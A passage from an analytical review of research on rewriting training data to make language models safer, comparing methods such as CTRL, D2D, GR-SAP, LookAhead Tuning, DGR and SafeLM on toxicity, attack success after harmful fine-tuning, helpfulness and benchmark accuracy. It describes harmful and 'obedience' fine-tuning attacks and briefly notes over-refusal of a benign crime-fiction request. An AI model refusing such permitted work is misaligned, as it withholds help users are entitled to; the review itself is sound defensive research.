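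The perplexity of LLaMA2-7B's output more than doubled. LLaMA2-7B is also the model used to measure perplexity, which favors its own untreated output, but Falcon-7B's perplexity more than doubled too. Variety fell by 38% to 51% across the six models. The continuations also became slightly shorter. For GPT2-XL, the average length fell from 17.9 to 16.4 tokens, and the share of empty continuations rose from 1.1% to 1.7%. Empty continuations can't be toxic, but they are too few to explain much of the drop in toxicity.

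This would have been hard to predict from checks on the revised corpus. Its distinct-1, the same measure for single words, fell from 0.051 to 0.045, but distinct-2 rose from 0.380 to 0.389, distinct-3 rose from 0.724 to 0.742, and the average text became slightly longer. Shao and colleagues conclude that text quality improved. The corpus figures measure variety across texts about many subjects, whereas the model figures measure it across 25 answers to one prompt. A corpus can therefore look as varied as before and still produce a model that gives similar answers to the same prompt.

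### Revision or fine-tuning?

It is hard to tell how much of this damage comes from revision. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned each model on only 640 pieces of rewritten hate speech, each at most 256 tokens long, and compared it with a model that had no extra training. Any fine-tuning on a few hundred short, informal posts might make a model's output shorter, less varied and harder to predict.

*UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) generates new text to which an ordinary model assigns a much higher probability than a toxic model does, then fine-tunes other models on that text. As a control, the study also fine-tuned models on text sampled from GPT2-XL without selecting it for safety.

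Fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B on this ordinary text left toxicity probability almost unchanged (0.58 to 0.57) but cut MMLU accuracy from 41.74% to 37.75%. On Falcon-7B, it lowered toxicity probability from 0.60 to 0.46 and accuracy from 39.32% to 34.49%. Both accuracy losses are larger than HSPD's, so fine-tuning alone could explain HSPD's losses on both models, but it can't explain most of the fall in toxicity.

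The cause of the rise in perplexity is less clear. The ordinary text slightly lowered LLaMA2-7B's perplexity, from 8.56 to 8.37, so something else must have raised it to 18.42 with HSPD. Token suppression is an unlikely cause, because perplexity was already 17.77 with text that Qwen had rewritten from the prompt alone. The cause could be the rewriting itself or the style of the original posts.

A model trained on the same 640 posts without revision would help separate these explanations. If its perplexity also rose to about 18, the posts would be the cause. Its toxicity would probably rise too, in which case the current comparison understates the benefit of revising hate speech rather than leaving it unchanged. A second control, trained on harmless posts of similar length and style, would show whether rewriting hate speech works better than replacing it with other text.

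The LLaMA2-7B results also raise doubts about HSPD's gentler form of suppression. Replacing it with ordinary contrastive decoding gave a toxicity probability of 0.15, a perplexity of 14.75 and an MMLU accuracy of 39.42%, all slightly better than HSPD's results, though variety was lower. HSPD did better on toxicity for OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B.

Shao and colleagues suggest using the revised corpus for pretraining too. Fine-tuning on 640 texts is weak evidence that this would work, since one pass through them takes only 40 training steps.

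### Learning from a model's own rewrites

Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, avoided some of these drawbacks by having a model revise its own output. In their method, self-reflective detoxification, the model first flags toxic words in its own writing, and the most frequent ones form a list of warning signs. The model then continues prompts from ToxiGen. Whenever it writes a listed word, it checks whether the text so far is toxic and, if so, rewrites it. Zhang and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer each rewrite over its original.

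The method has no combined score. The toxic original serves as an example of what not to write, whereas HSPD throws it away.

The share of toxic outputs fell from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 37.1% to 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. MMLU accuracy did not fall in any of the four models tested. It rose from 47.5% to 47.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 60.5% to 63.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on a school mathematics test fell by one percentage point for Llama and rose by one for Qwen. Zhang and colleagues credit the use of self-generated text, which fits the earlier finding that self-distillation protects a model better than training on other people's answers.

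Training on pairs from ParaDetox, a set of human rewrites, reduced toxicity less in all four models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because three of the four models were trained on ParaDetox with a learning rate ten times lower. The learning rate sets the size of each training update.

The rewrites were also less faithful than the human rewrites in ParaDetox, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.785 against 0.933. Their J was still higher (0.773 against 0.697) because their higher fluency (0.985 against 0.771) more than offset the lower similarity. The two sets started from different toxic texts, which may explain part of the gap.

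The instructions probably explain some of it too. The model is told to preserve the core meaning, but also to focus on "growth and potential rather than criticism". In one example from the instructions, "That idea is dumb and won't work" becomes "That idea might need some refinement to be more effective". This revision removes both the insult and the claim that the idea won't work.

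## Effects on helpfulness and task skill after fine-tuning

Revising training text for safety could make a model worse at answering ordinary questions or at learning a new task. The CTRL and D2D experiments test for the first risk with the helpfulness score. More recent fine-tuning studies test for the second with mathematics, medical questions and other tasks that have known answers.

### CTRL's results

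Liu and colleagues tested CTRL on Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and ChatGLM-6B. Their main experiment simulated pretraining on these finished models, using datasets of 2,000 or 10,000 texts, 5% of them harmful. They trained each model with and without an equal number of revised texts, going through the data 50 times, and then gave it harmful queries from the AdvBench test set.

The 71% reduction in attack success reported in the abstract is the relative drop for Llama-3-8B with 2,000 texts. The share of harmful queries that succeeded fell from 81.5% to 23.5%, or 58 percentage points. Dilution of the harmful texts can't explain this improvement, because adding 100 revised texts to this dataset lowers the harmful share only from 5% to 4.8%.

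With 10,000 texts, CTRL lowered Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 74.2% to 13.7% and raised its helpfulness score from 3.62 to 3.95. For Llama-2-7B, the rate fell from 82.7% to 28.1%, while helpfulness barely changed (3.59 to 3.64).

Liu and colleagues report that helpfulness rose in most cases, but they name one exception, Llama-3-8B trained on 10,000 texts that included obedience examples, which teach a model to follow any instruction. They suggest that obedience makes answers richer, so a defence that weakens obedience also makes answers slightly less helpful. They also say that small models like ChatGLM-6B are especially susceptible to obedience examples. Their other results only partly support the suggested link between obedience and helpfulness. Without CTRL, both Llama models were more helpful after fine-tuning on obedience examples than on explicitly harmful ones, but Vicuna-7B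 and ChatGLM-6B were less helpful.

CTRL protects less well when the harmful fine-tuning comes later. Liu and colleagues tested this by revising 25% of the 2,000-text dataset, training the models on it, and then fine-tuning them on either 50 explicitly harmful examples or 10 obedience examples. The table shows the change from no CTRL to CTRL.

| Model | Attack success, explicitly harmful | Helpfulness | Attack success, obedience | Helpfulness |
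|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.2% → 43.1% | 3.53 → 3.88 | 78.3% → 32.7% | 3.76 → 3.97 |
| Llama-2-7B | 97.9% → 56.3% | 3.38 → 3.67 | 94.2% → 43.3% | 3.68 → 3.90 |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% → 63.7% | 2.83 → 3.09 | 98.5% → 57.1% | 2.69 → 2.88 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 100% → 83.5% | 3.04 → 3.16 | 100% → 71.5% | 2.66 → 2.91 |

Even with five times as many revised texts as in the first experiment, the attack success rate with explicitly harmful examples fell by only 55% for Llama-3-8B and 17% for ChatGLM-6B in relative terms. The protection failed against larger numbers of harmful examples.

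A developer who already has safety examples may not need CTRL. Liu and colleagues also tested it on texts about safety instead of everyday answers. Training on the unrevised safety texts apparently gave Llama-3-8B an attack success rate of 20.9%, slightly below the 23.5% from revised everyday answers. Revising the safety texts still lowered the rate to 9.6% and left helpfulness almost the same (3.71 before, 3.69 after).

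### D2D's results

To evaluate D2D, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 texts, 10% of them harmful. They then tested safety on 2,500 queries and helpfulness on 15,000 everyday questions. D2D's revised texts can be used before, during, or after the harmful fine-tuning, or at all three stages. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The Seal method selects training examples without rewriting them.

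| Defence | Safety rate, explicitly harmful | Helpfulness | Safety rate, obedience | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 3.74 | 21.8% | 3.89 |
| Ordinary safety data | 82.7% | 3.62 | 84.8% | 3.74 |
| Self-distillation | 87.8% | 3.57 | 64.2% | 3.44 |
| Seal | 93.4% | 3.76 | 77.9% | 3.67 |
| Deleting the most surprising half | 51.2% | 3.39 | 55.4% | 3.61 |
| D2D before | 44.6% | 3.82 | 48.5% | 3.91 |
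| D2D during | 83.6% | 3.80 | 85.2% | 3.93 |
| D2D after | 91.7% | 3.86 | 93.6% | 3.96 |
| D2D at all stages | 99.2% | 3.91 | 100% | 4.02 |

Using D2D at all stages gave the highest safety rate and helpfulness score for all four models, including Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B. Across the four models and two attacks, it raised helpfulness by an average of 0.22 points over no defence. Using D2D at only one stage also raised helpfulness, except that adding revised texts during the explicitly harmful fine-tuning of Mistral-7B lowered its score from 3.51 to 3.44.

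The all-stage version has an advantage over the other defences because it includes extra rounds of training before and after the attack. "D2D during" is a fairer comparison with methods that only change the fine-tuning data. On Llama-3-8B, "D2D during" was less safe than Seal against explicitly harmful examples but safer against obedience examples, and it was slightly more helpful in both cases.

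Deleting training texts lowered helpfulness, but whether the deleted texts were surprising seems to have mattered little. After explicitly harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B scored 3.39 after removing the most surprising half of the data and 3.42 after removing a random half. Mistral-7B scored 2.80 and 2.81 respectively, down from 3.51. Helpfulness probably fell because the models had less data to learn from.

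### Does ordinary safety data make a model less useful?

Liu and colleagues argue that adding ordinary safety data "notably reduces LLM usefulness", which is one of their reasons for revising everyday text instead.

In their results, safety data had a small and inconsistent effect on helpfulness. Compared with no defence, it lowered helpfulness in six of the eight combinations of model and attack, but raised it slightly for Vicuna-13B (3.63 to 3.65) and Mistral-7B (3.51 to 3.56) after explicitly harmful fine-tuning. Across all eight, helpfulness fell by an average of 0.08 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

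Revised text was not always better than safety data. Adding safety data during the explicitly harmful fine-tuning gave Mistral-7B a safety rate of 84.5% and a helpfulness score of 3.56, while adding D2D's revised texts at the same stage gave it 72.2% and 3.44. D2D did better on both measures for the other three models. Its advantage in helpfulness looks real on this rubric, but the results don't support a general rule that safety data makes models less useful.

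### What happens without the helpfulness floor

Removing D2D's helpfulness floor made the trained models less helpful and less safe. For Llama-3-8B after explicitly harmful fine-tuning, removing the floor lowered the helpfulness score from 3.91 to 1.18 and the safety rate from 99.2% to 68.7%. The other three models scored between 1.01 and 1.51 for helpfulness, close to the minimum of 1, and had safety rates between 54.5% and 71.2%.

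In this case, the stricter quality check improved safety by about 30 percentage points, even though it could have left less room for safety wording. This is probably because a model can learn cautious habits from a readable answer that includes safety advice, but learns much less from fragments.

The remaining 68.7% is hard to interpret. Some of it may come from safety phrases that survived in the fragments, and some from incoherence, since a model that can't write a useful answer about cooking rice probably can't write one to a harmful query either. A judge could count both kinds of response as safe.

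A model can score high on helpfulness and still be unsafe. Without the list of safety phrases, Llama-3-8B still scored 3.84 for helpfulness, but its safety rate was only 52.6%.

### How much the helpfulness scores show

The gains in the CTRL and D2D tables are relative to models that had just gone through harmful training. Neither table includes the original model or a model fine-tuned on the same data without the harmful examples. D2D may therefore have raised the score from 3.74 to 3.91 by improving on the original model or by repairing some of the damage from the attack, and repair seems the more likely explanation for at least part of the gain.

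The rubric is also a problem, because Liu and colleagues use it both to select revised texts and to grade the trained models. If GPT-4o gives higher scores to long answers with cautious advice, a trained model will learn to write them and score well, whether or not users would find them more useful. The BERTScore of the trained model's answers is a partial check, and it rose from 0.85 to 0.88 for Llama-3-8B.

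The differences are small. The helpfulness score averages four ratings, so a gain of 0.17 means the four ratings combined rise by 0.68 points per answer on average. That is equivalent to one extra point on one criterion in about two-thirds of answers. With 15,000 test questions, the choice of questions is unlikely to produce a difference of that size, but variation between training runs might.

Neither paper tests the trained models on mathematics, factual knowledge or code. The test questions for D2D come from the same three public collections as its training data, so the results mainly show that the models can still answer familiar kinds of question. Liu and colleagues leave tests in specialised fields, such as medicine, to future work.

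### GR-SAP replaces unsafe answers with refusals

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) measured task accuracy directly in *GR-SAP*. Their method protects a model's refusals during benign fine-tuning by mixing in safety examples that the model generates. These examples are useful because developers rarely publish their original safety data.

GR-SAP first has the model write queries about 38 subjects, such as theft and privacy violations, and then answer them. Filters remove near-duplicates, off-topic queries, and the 5% of queries with the highest perplexity and the 5% with the lowest. A separate safety classifier then checks the answers. When it flags one as unsafe, GR-SAP gives the model the query again, states that the request is harmful and asks for a refusal. The prompt doesn't include the unsafe answer, so this "revision" replaces the answer entirely.

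The safety examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data, and half of them, where possible, are these replaced answers. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models separately on five tasks: school mathematics, harder mathematics, sentence completion, pronoun puzzles and medical questions. They ran each experiment three times. The table averages the results over the five tasks and compares GR-SAP with AEGIS, a public safety dataset.

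| Model | Harmful answers: no safety data | AEGIS | GR-SAP | Task accuracy: no safety data | AEGIS | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 0.95% | 2.53% | 0.50% | 59.7% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 3.62% | 0.58% | 64.8% | 65.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 11.78% | 10.70% | 71.7% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 12.81% | 13.68% | 60.6% | 59.4% | 57.4% |

Three of the models lost about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Fang and colleagues call the degradation minimal, which is fair for those three but not for Mistral. Its accuracy fell from 56.93% to 52.71% on medical questions and from 82.35% to 73.09% on pronoun puzzles. Random guessing would score 50% on the puzzles, which have two options, so Mistral lost more than a quarter of its margin over guessing. AEGIS made Mistral slightly safer than GR-SAP did and reduced its accuracy less.

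The AEGIS results are also relevant to the claim that ordinary safety data harms usefulness. Fine-tuning on AEGIS lowered average accuracy on these tasks by at most 0.3 points for three models and by 1.2 points for Mistral. The choice of dataset matters more for safety. Fine-tuning on BeaverTails, another public dataset, raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 6.28% to 31.60%, even though Fang and colleagues had kept only answers labeled "safe".

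Llama 3 gave harmful answers 0.58% of the time when unsafe training answers were replaced and 4.99% when they were deleted, while average accuracy was nearly the same (64.6% and 64.8%). Fang and colleagues explain that the queries a model answers unsafely are the ones it most needs to learn to refuse. However, replacement also shows the model these queries far more often than they would occur naturally, since unsafe answers are usually under 10% of the generated data. OLMo2, which was already fairly safe, hardly benefited from replacement (0.50%, against 0.55% with deletion).

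When Fang and colleagues raised the share of safety data from 10% to 30% in the school mathematics experiment, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one difficult test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest that too much added data makes the model drift. Another possibility is that the difficult examples ran out. A 30% share of the 7,168 training examples is about 2,150. Half of those should be replaced answers, and the model may not have produced that many unsafe answers to replace.

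Some of the replaced answers may not have been harmful. In one, Llama 3 agreed to write a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. Training a model to refuse such requests could cause over-refusal, which none of the five tasks would detect.

### LookAhead Tuning leaves the answer intact

A developer can avoid losing information from an answer by changing the query instead. *LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by putting the start of the answer in the query. One version adds the first six tokens of the real answer to the end of the query. The other adds a stock phrase, "Let's solve this problem.", to both the query and the start of the answer. Both versions change only the training data, so users of the finished model write their queries as usual.

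The method relies on the finding that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of a response. If the query already contains those tokens, the model can predict them easily, so training should do little to change how it starts its answers. The model still learns the task from the rest of the answer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems and, separately, on summaries of chat conversations. They scored each summary by counting the words it shared with a human-written one. The safety figures are averages over the two tasks. The last column shows results from a harder test, in which the model has to continue a harmful answer from its first three tokens.

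| Training data | Mathematics accuracy | Summary score | Safety rate | Safety rate, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.69 | 25.07 | 99.39% | 90.30% |
| Unchanged | 42.91 | 52.74 | 82.88% | 38.79% |
| Self-distillation | 34.32 | 30.89 | 94.40% | 56.97% |
| LookAhead, real opening | 38.21 | 51.08 | 96.67% | 55.00% |
| LookAhead, stock phrase | 40.79 | 51.69 | 98.03% | 59.55% |

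The stock phrase kept about 93% of the average gain from ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 31% for self-distillation. It was also safer on both tests, added under 3% to training time and needed no generated text.

Self-distillation may not be as bad for task skill as these figures suggest. A model that learns from its own summaries will use its own wording, so its summaries will share fewer words with the human ones even if they cover the same points. The mathematics score could also understate the model's skill. In the example Liu, Wang and colleagues print, the rewritten solution reaches the right answer but drops the symbols that mark the final answer in the original. If the grader relies on those symbols, it will mark some correct solutions wrong.

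Giving more tokens of the real answer as the opening made the model safer but worse at mathematics, probably because it had less of the solution to work out itself. A string of random letters worked almost as well as the stock phrase, which suggests that the opening's predictability matters more than its meaning.

The safety rates are based on a lenient threshold. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as unsafe, so a response that contained prohibited content but didn't fully carry out the request could score 4 and count as safe. The experiments cover only one model and only benign fine-tuning. Leaving every answer intact would also preserve any harmful answers in the training data.

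### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and safety training can damage this ability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 safety examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs every harmful query with the same short thought and an immediate refusal. The other, SafeChain, has long chains of thought that consider the request before giving a safe answer. The table gives each model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the share of harmful queries it answered harmfully.

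| Model | GPQA: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | Harmful answers: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59% | 35.35% | 51.52% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.56% | 40.40% | 54.55% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.49% | 34.85% | 41.41% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

Fine-tuning on short refusals made the models much safer but much worse at reasoning. After training on 1,000 of them, s1.1-32B's average accuracy on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.40% to 32.49%. The non-reasoning model it was built from scored 40.76%, so the refusals removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added.

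Training on reasoned answers reduced accuracy less, but it also improved safety less. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's accuracy by 8 points without reducing its harmful answers. It is therefore unclear which kind of answer loses less accuracy for the same gain in safety. SafeChain might lower accuracy just as much if a developer used enough of it to bring harmful answers down to 1%.

DeepSeek32B lost only one percentage point on GPQA after fine-tuning on SafeChain, or about two questions out of 198. The SafeChain answers came from a larger DeepSeek model, so their style was probably similar to DeepSeek32B's own. Huang and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning does less damage when the text resembles the model's own output.

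In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by having a model rewrite the safety data before training on it. In their method, DGR, they prompt the model to express each chain of thought in its own words and each answer naturally. They restore the original if the rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or contains comments about the rewriting task. They applied DGR to three safety datasets and trained s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model that had averaged 57.8% accuracy on four reasoning tests before this training.

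| Safety dataset | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten | Safety rate, original text | Safety rate, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered most of the skill lost with DirectRefusal and more than half of the skill lost with R1-ACT, with little or no loss of safety. This is the clearest case here of revised text preserving skill. The original R1-ACT reduced skill almost as much as DirectRefusal, even though its answers work through the problem in three set steps, so including reasoning in the training answers doesn't guarantee a small loss.

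DGR's rewriting may help partly by making the training text less repetitive, as well as by making its wording more familiar. DirectRefusal and R1-ACT both repeat a fixed pattern, which could teach a model to follow that pattern instead of reasoning. STAR-1 is more diverse, and rewriting helped it least. Because DGR makes both changes at once, these results can't separate their effects.

The exact accuracy figures also call for caution, because some of the changes after safety training could reflect response length or format rather than reasoning. Before any safety training, the reasoning model s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. That is half the 57.4% scored by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens per response, and s1.1-7B may often have run out of space or used the wrong format.

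Other researchers have used no borrowed text. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the ThinkSafe method instructs the model to refuse, uses a safety classifier to filter the reasoning and refusals it writes, and trains the model on those that pass.

### Why model-written text causes less forgetting

A model forgets when training on new text changes parameters that its old skills depend on. Text that the model already predicts well changes them less. For a token with probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to the token's score, before the software converts scores to probabilities, is

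∂(−log p) / ∂z = p − 1

A token that the model gives probability p produces a push of size 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.05 gives a push of 0.95, 19 times as strong as the push of 0.05 from a token with a probability of 0.95. LookAhead Tuning uses this effect on the first few tokens of an answer, and DGR uses it on the whole text.

Text sampled from the model itself has a further advantage. Let P be the original model's distribution over answers to a query, and Q the distribution of the model during training. The average loss on answers sampled from P is

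E[−log Q(y)] = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

where H(P) is the entropy of P, which training can't change, and KL(P ‖ Q) measures how far Q has moved from P. This second term is zero only when Q and P are the same. At the start of training they are the same, so the model's own answers exert no push on average. Once other data has moved the model, they pull it back towards its original behaviour. This is why mixing in a model's own safe answers, as GR-SAP does, can protect its refusals while it learns a new task.

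This argument applies only approximately to rewritten text. In DGR and self-distillation, the model sees a reference text as it writes, but must later learn to produce the result without one. CTRL fits the argument less well because it keeps only the least surprising candidates. These aren't a representative sample of the model's writing, so training on them pushes the model towards its most predictable answers.

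Xie and colleagues provide some experimental support. Training on more of the original safety data moved the model further from its starting point and worsened its reasoning, while replacing more of that data with rewritten text kept the model closer and improved its reasoning. GR-SAP's comparison on OLMo2, whose developers published their safety data, provides less support. Task accuracy was almost identical with the model's own text (59.5%) and the original safety data (59.6%). However, OLMo2 had already trained on the original data, so that text was probably familiar too.

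Familiar text also teaches a model less. If a customer wants the model to learn something new, the surprising tokens may be the ones that matter, such as an unfamiliar drug name or a required format. This could explain part of self-distillation's poor task scores in the LookAhead experiments. This drawback matters less for safety data, since the model usually already knows how to refuse. Xie and colleagues found that as few as 10 examples could restore refusals.

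D2D seems to contradict this, because it selects the most surprising text and still reports more helpful models. But it revises only a small share of the data, and its helpfulness scores wouldn't necessarily reflect a loss of knowledge or of skill in mathematics or reasoning.

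## Effects on general capability after pretraining

A model gains most of its general capability during pretraining, so revising text at that stage could do more damage than revising fine-tuning data. Researchers have tested this less often because each comparison requires pretraining another model. The main experiments all use models with fewer than two billion parameters.

### Building SafeLM's training text

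In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues developed SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its download page, locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*, lists a training budget of 600 billion tokens. The training text consists of educational web pages, mathematics, programming questions and synthetic textbooks.

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Two classifiers that were cheaper to run then scored the rest: a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same instructions, and a small embedding model fine-tuned on the rated sample. Each page received the higher of the two scores. This catches more unsafe pages but also flags more harmless ones, so some of the text in the rewriting pipeline was already safe.

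What happened next depended on the score:

- Pages that scored 0 stayed as they were.
- For pages that scored 1 to 3, Llama-3.1-8B wrote safer versions in 12 formats. This produced over 100 billion tokens.
- Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. Llama-3.1-8B then turned these dialogues into moral-education texts, written like articles on an educational website.

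The final version also uses harmfulness tags, the special markers described earlier, at a rate of 5% of the length of each unsafe text. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

The tags allow a method called Safe Beam Search to guide the model's answers. The search extends several candidate answers at once. After each new token, it checks how likely the marker is to come next, drops the half of the candidates where the marker is most likely, and keeps the most probable of the rest. Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the marker's probability after each is 0.20, 0.01, 0.15 and 0.02. The search drops the first and third. If it keeps only one candidate, it continues with the second, even though the first was more probable. The search drops half the candidates even when all of them are harmless, so it could also affect ordinary answers.

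### Attack success after each step

Maini and colleagues gave every version much the same instruction and safety training, then tested it after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics problems.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| + moral-education texts | 20.0% |
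| + tags and Safe Beam Search | about 8% |

Rewriting the moderately unsafe pages lowered the rate by only 5.2 percentage points compared with unfiltered text. Most of the remaining improvement came from the refusal dialogues and the tags. The refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points and moral education by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues write that moral education "brings the largest gain". The effect of moral education is also hard to isolate because its texts retell the refusal dialogues, so adding more dialogues might have worked equally well.

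The tags seem to need to be introduced during pretraining. When Maini and colleagues added them only during instruction training, the attack success rate after benign fine-tuning was about 30%.

### Does the benchmark table show no loss?

The table below gives the models' accuracy on nine standard tests, along with the score that random guessing would get.

| Test | Guessing | Unfiltered | Score 0 only | + rewrites | + refusals and moral education |
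|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25% | 45.1% | 46.4% | 46.9% | 45.8% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25% | 76.0% | 77.2% | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 18.8% | 20.2% | 20.9% | 20.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 25% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 40.6% | 40.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50% | 77.2% | 75.2% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
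| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 0% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 33.0% | 33.3% |
| Winogrande (pronoun puzzles) | 50% | 57.5% | 58.6% | 61.2% | 60.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 27.4% | 27.1% | 28.7% | 28.8% |
| Average | | 42.8% | 42.7% | 43.5% | 42.9% |

The average hardly changes. Given the number of questions in each test, the choice of questions alone could shift the difference between two averages by about one point in either direction. The table therefore rules out a large average loss, but not a small one.

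Two of the tests are nearly useless for detecting a loss of general capability. All four models scored about as well as random guessing on CommonsenseQA and only slightly better on MMLU, so their scores had almost no room to fall.

The largest relative drop was on GSM8K, where the final model solved about 30 fewer of the 1,319 problems than the unfiltered model, a drop of a third. A later model trained on the same kinds of text as the final model scored 7.4%, which suggests that the score varies a lot between training runs. Without that later result, the refusals and moral-education texts would be the likely cause of the drop, because the model with rewritten pages alone did slightly better than the unfiltered one.

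The drop in TriviaQA is smaller, but the test has nearly 18,000 questions, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain it. Adding rewritten pages to the safest text lowered the score from 34.6% to 33.0%, even though rewriting is supposed to save facts that deletion would lose. The rewrites may leave out names and dates, as the Duluth dialogue does, but a difference between training runs could also explain the drop.

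The table also omits the safest model, which used tags and Safe Beam Search and had an attack success rate of 8.4%. The last model in the table had a rate of 20.0%. In the published abstract, Maini and colleagues report that attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4% "with no performance degradation on general tasks". The results do support the claim that a 1.7-billion-parameter model can learn from a lot of revised text without a large average loss on mostly multiple-choice tests.

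### When to introduce revised text

Revised text might do less damage if a model first learned from ordinary text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same architecture and SafeLM's datasets. Three models switched from only safe text to the full mixture after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens. A fourth model, shown as 100% in the table, never switched.

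| Test | 0% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 42.9% | 43.5% | 41.8% | 42.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.7% | 22.9% | 21.1% | 21.6% |
| GSM8K | 7.4% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 42.6% | 39.8% | 41.6% | 42.8% |
| PIQA | 76.6% | 76.0% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| TriviaQA | 12.7% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Winogrande | 58.8% | 58.7% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Average | 37.2% | 36.7% | 35.6% | 36.1% |

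Introducing the revised text from the start gave the best average. The safest time to introduce it depended on how the model generated its answers. With Safe Beam Search, starting immediately was safest. With ordinary sampling, the models that switched after 20% or 60% were safest before benign fine-tuning, and the 20% model was safest afterwards.

The capability advantage of using revised text early comes entirely from GSM8K and TriviaQA. On the other five tests, the model that used revised text throughout averaged 48.1%, compared with 48.4% for the model that never used it.

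The TriviaQA scores may depend more on the form of the answers than on knowledge. Sam and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, and the scores were far below the 33% to 35% that Maini and colleagues found for very similar models. Without an example to follow, a model that has learned an answer may still not give it in the short form that the grader accepts. SafeLM's dialogues and lessons contain many questions with direct answers, so they could teach this form without adding any facts. In the table by Maini and colleagues, revised text slightly lowered TriviaQA scores instead of doubling them.

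The models differ in the amount of rewritten text they saw as well as in timing, because those that switched earlier saw more of it. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. Capability comes closer to rising steadily, since the average falls from the 0% model to the 20% model and again to the 60% model. Giving each model the same total amount of rewritten text, at different times, would separate the effect of timing from that of amount.

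### Could good synthetic text hide a cost?

Sam and colleagues attribute the good capability results to "the model's efficient learning from high-quality synthetic data". If they are right, the clear, well-organised writing in revised text might make the model more capable, while missing details and repeated refusals would make it less capable. The net effect could be close to zero even if the safety content reduced capability.

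The existing experiments can't test this, because they change the style and the safety content together. A developer could separate them by having the same 8-billion-parameter model rewrite the same pages in the same formats, but without the safety instructions. If U is a model's accuracy after training on the unmodified pages, N after these neutral rewrites, and S after the safety rewrites, then

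S − U = (N − U) + (S − N)

The first term on the right is the benefit of rewriting, and the second is the effect of the safety content. If U is 42.8%, N is 45.8% and S is 42.9%, the developer would see a gain of 0.1 points over the unmodified pages, even though the safety content lowered the score by 2.9 points.

Neutral rewriting could plausibly produce a gain of this kind, since Niklaus and colleagues greatly raised reading scores by putting pages into tables. The results of Maini and colleagues also fit the explanation loosely. Adding rewritten pages raised the average from 42.7% to 43.5%, and adding refusals and moral education lowered it to 42.9%. Both changes are small enough to be chance.

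Sam and colleagues' comparison also lacks a model trained on unfiltered text. It can therefore show whether revising unsafe pages is better than leaving them out, but not whether the whole approach reduces general ability compared with ordinary pretraining.

### Rewriting or deleting toxic sentences

Deleting toxic text can harm a model because the text contained something useful or just because the model has less text to learn from. To distinguish these explanations, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained one model after deleting toxic sentences and another after deleting the same number of harmless ones. The SafeLM experiments lack this control.

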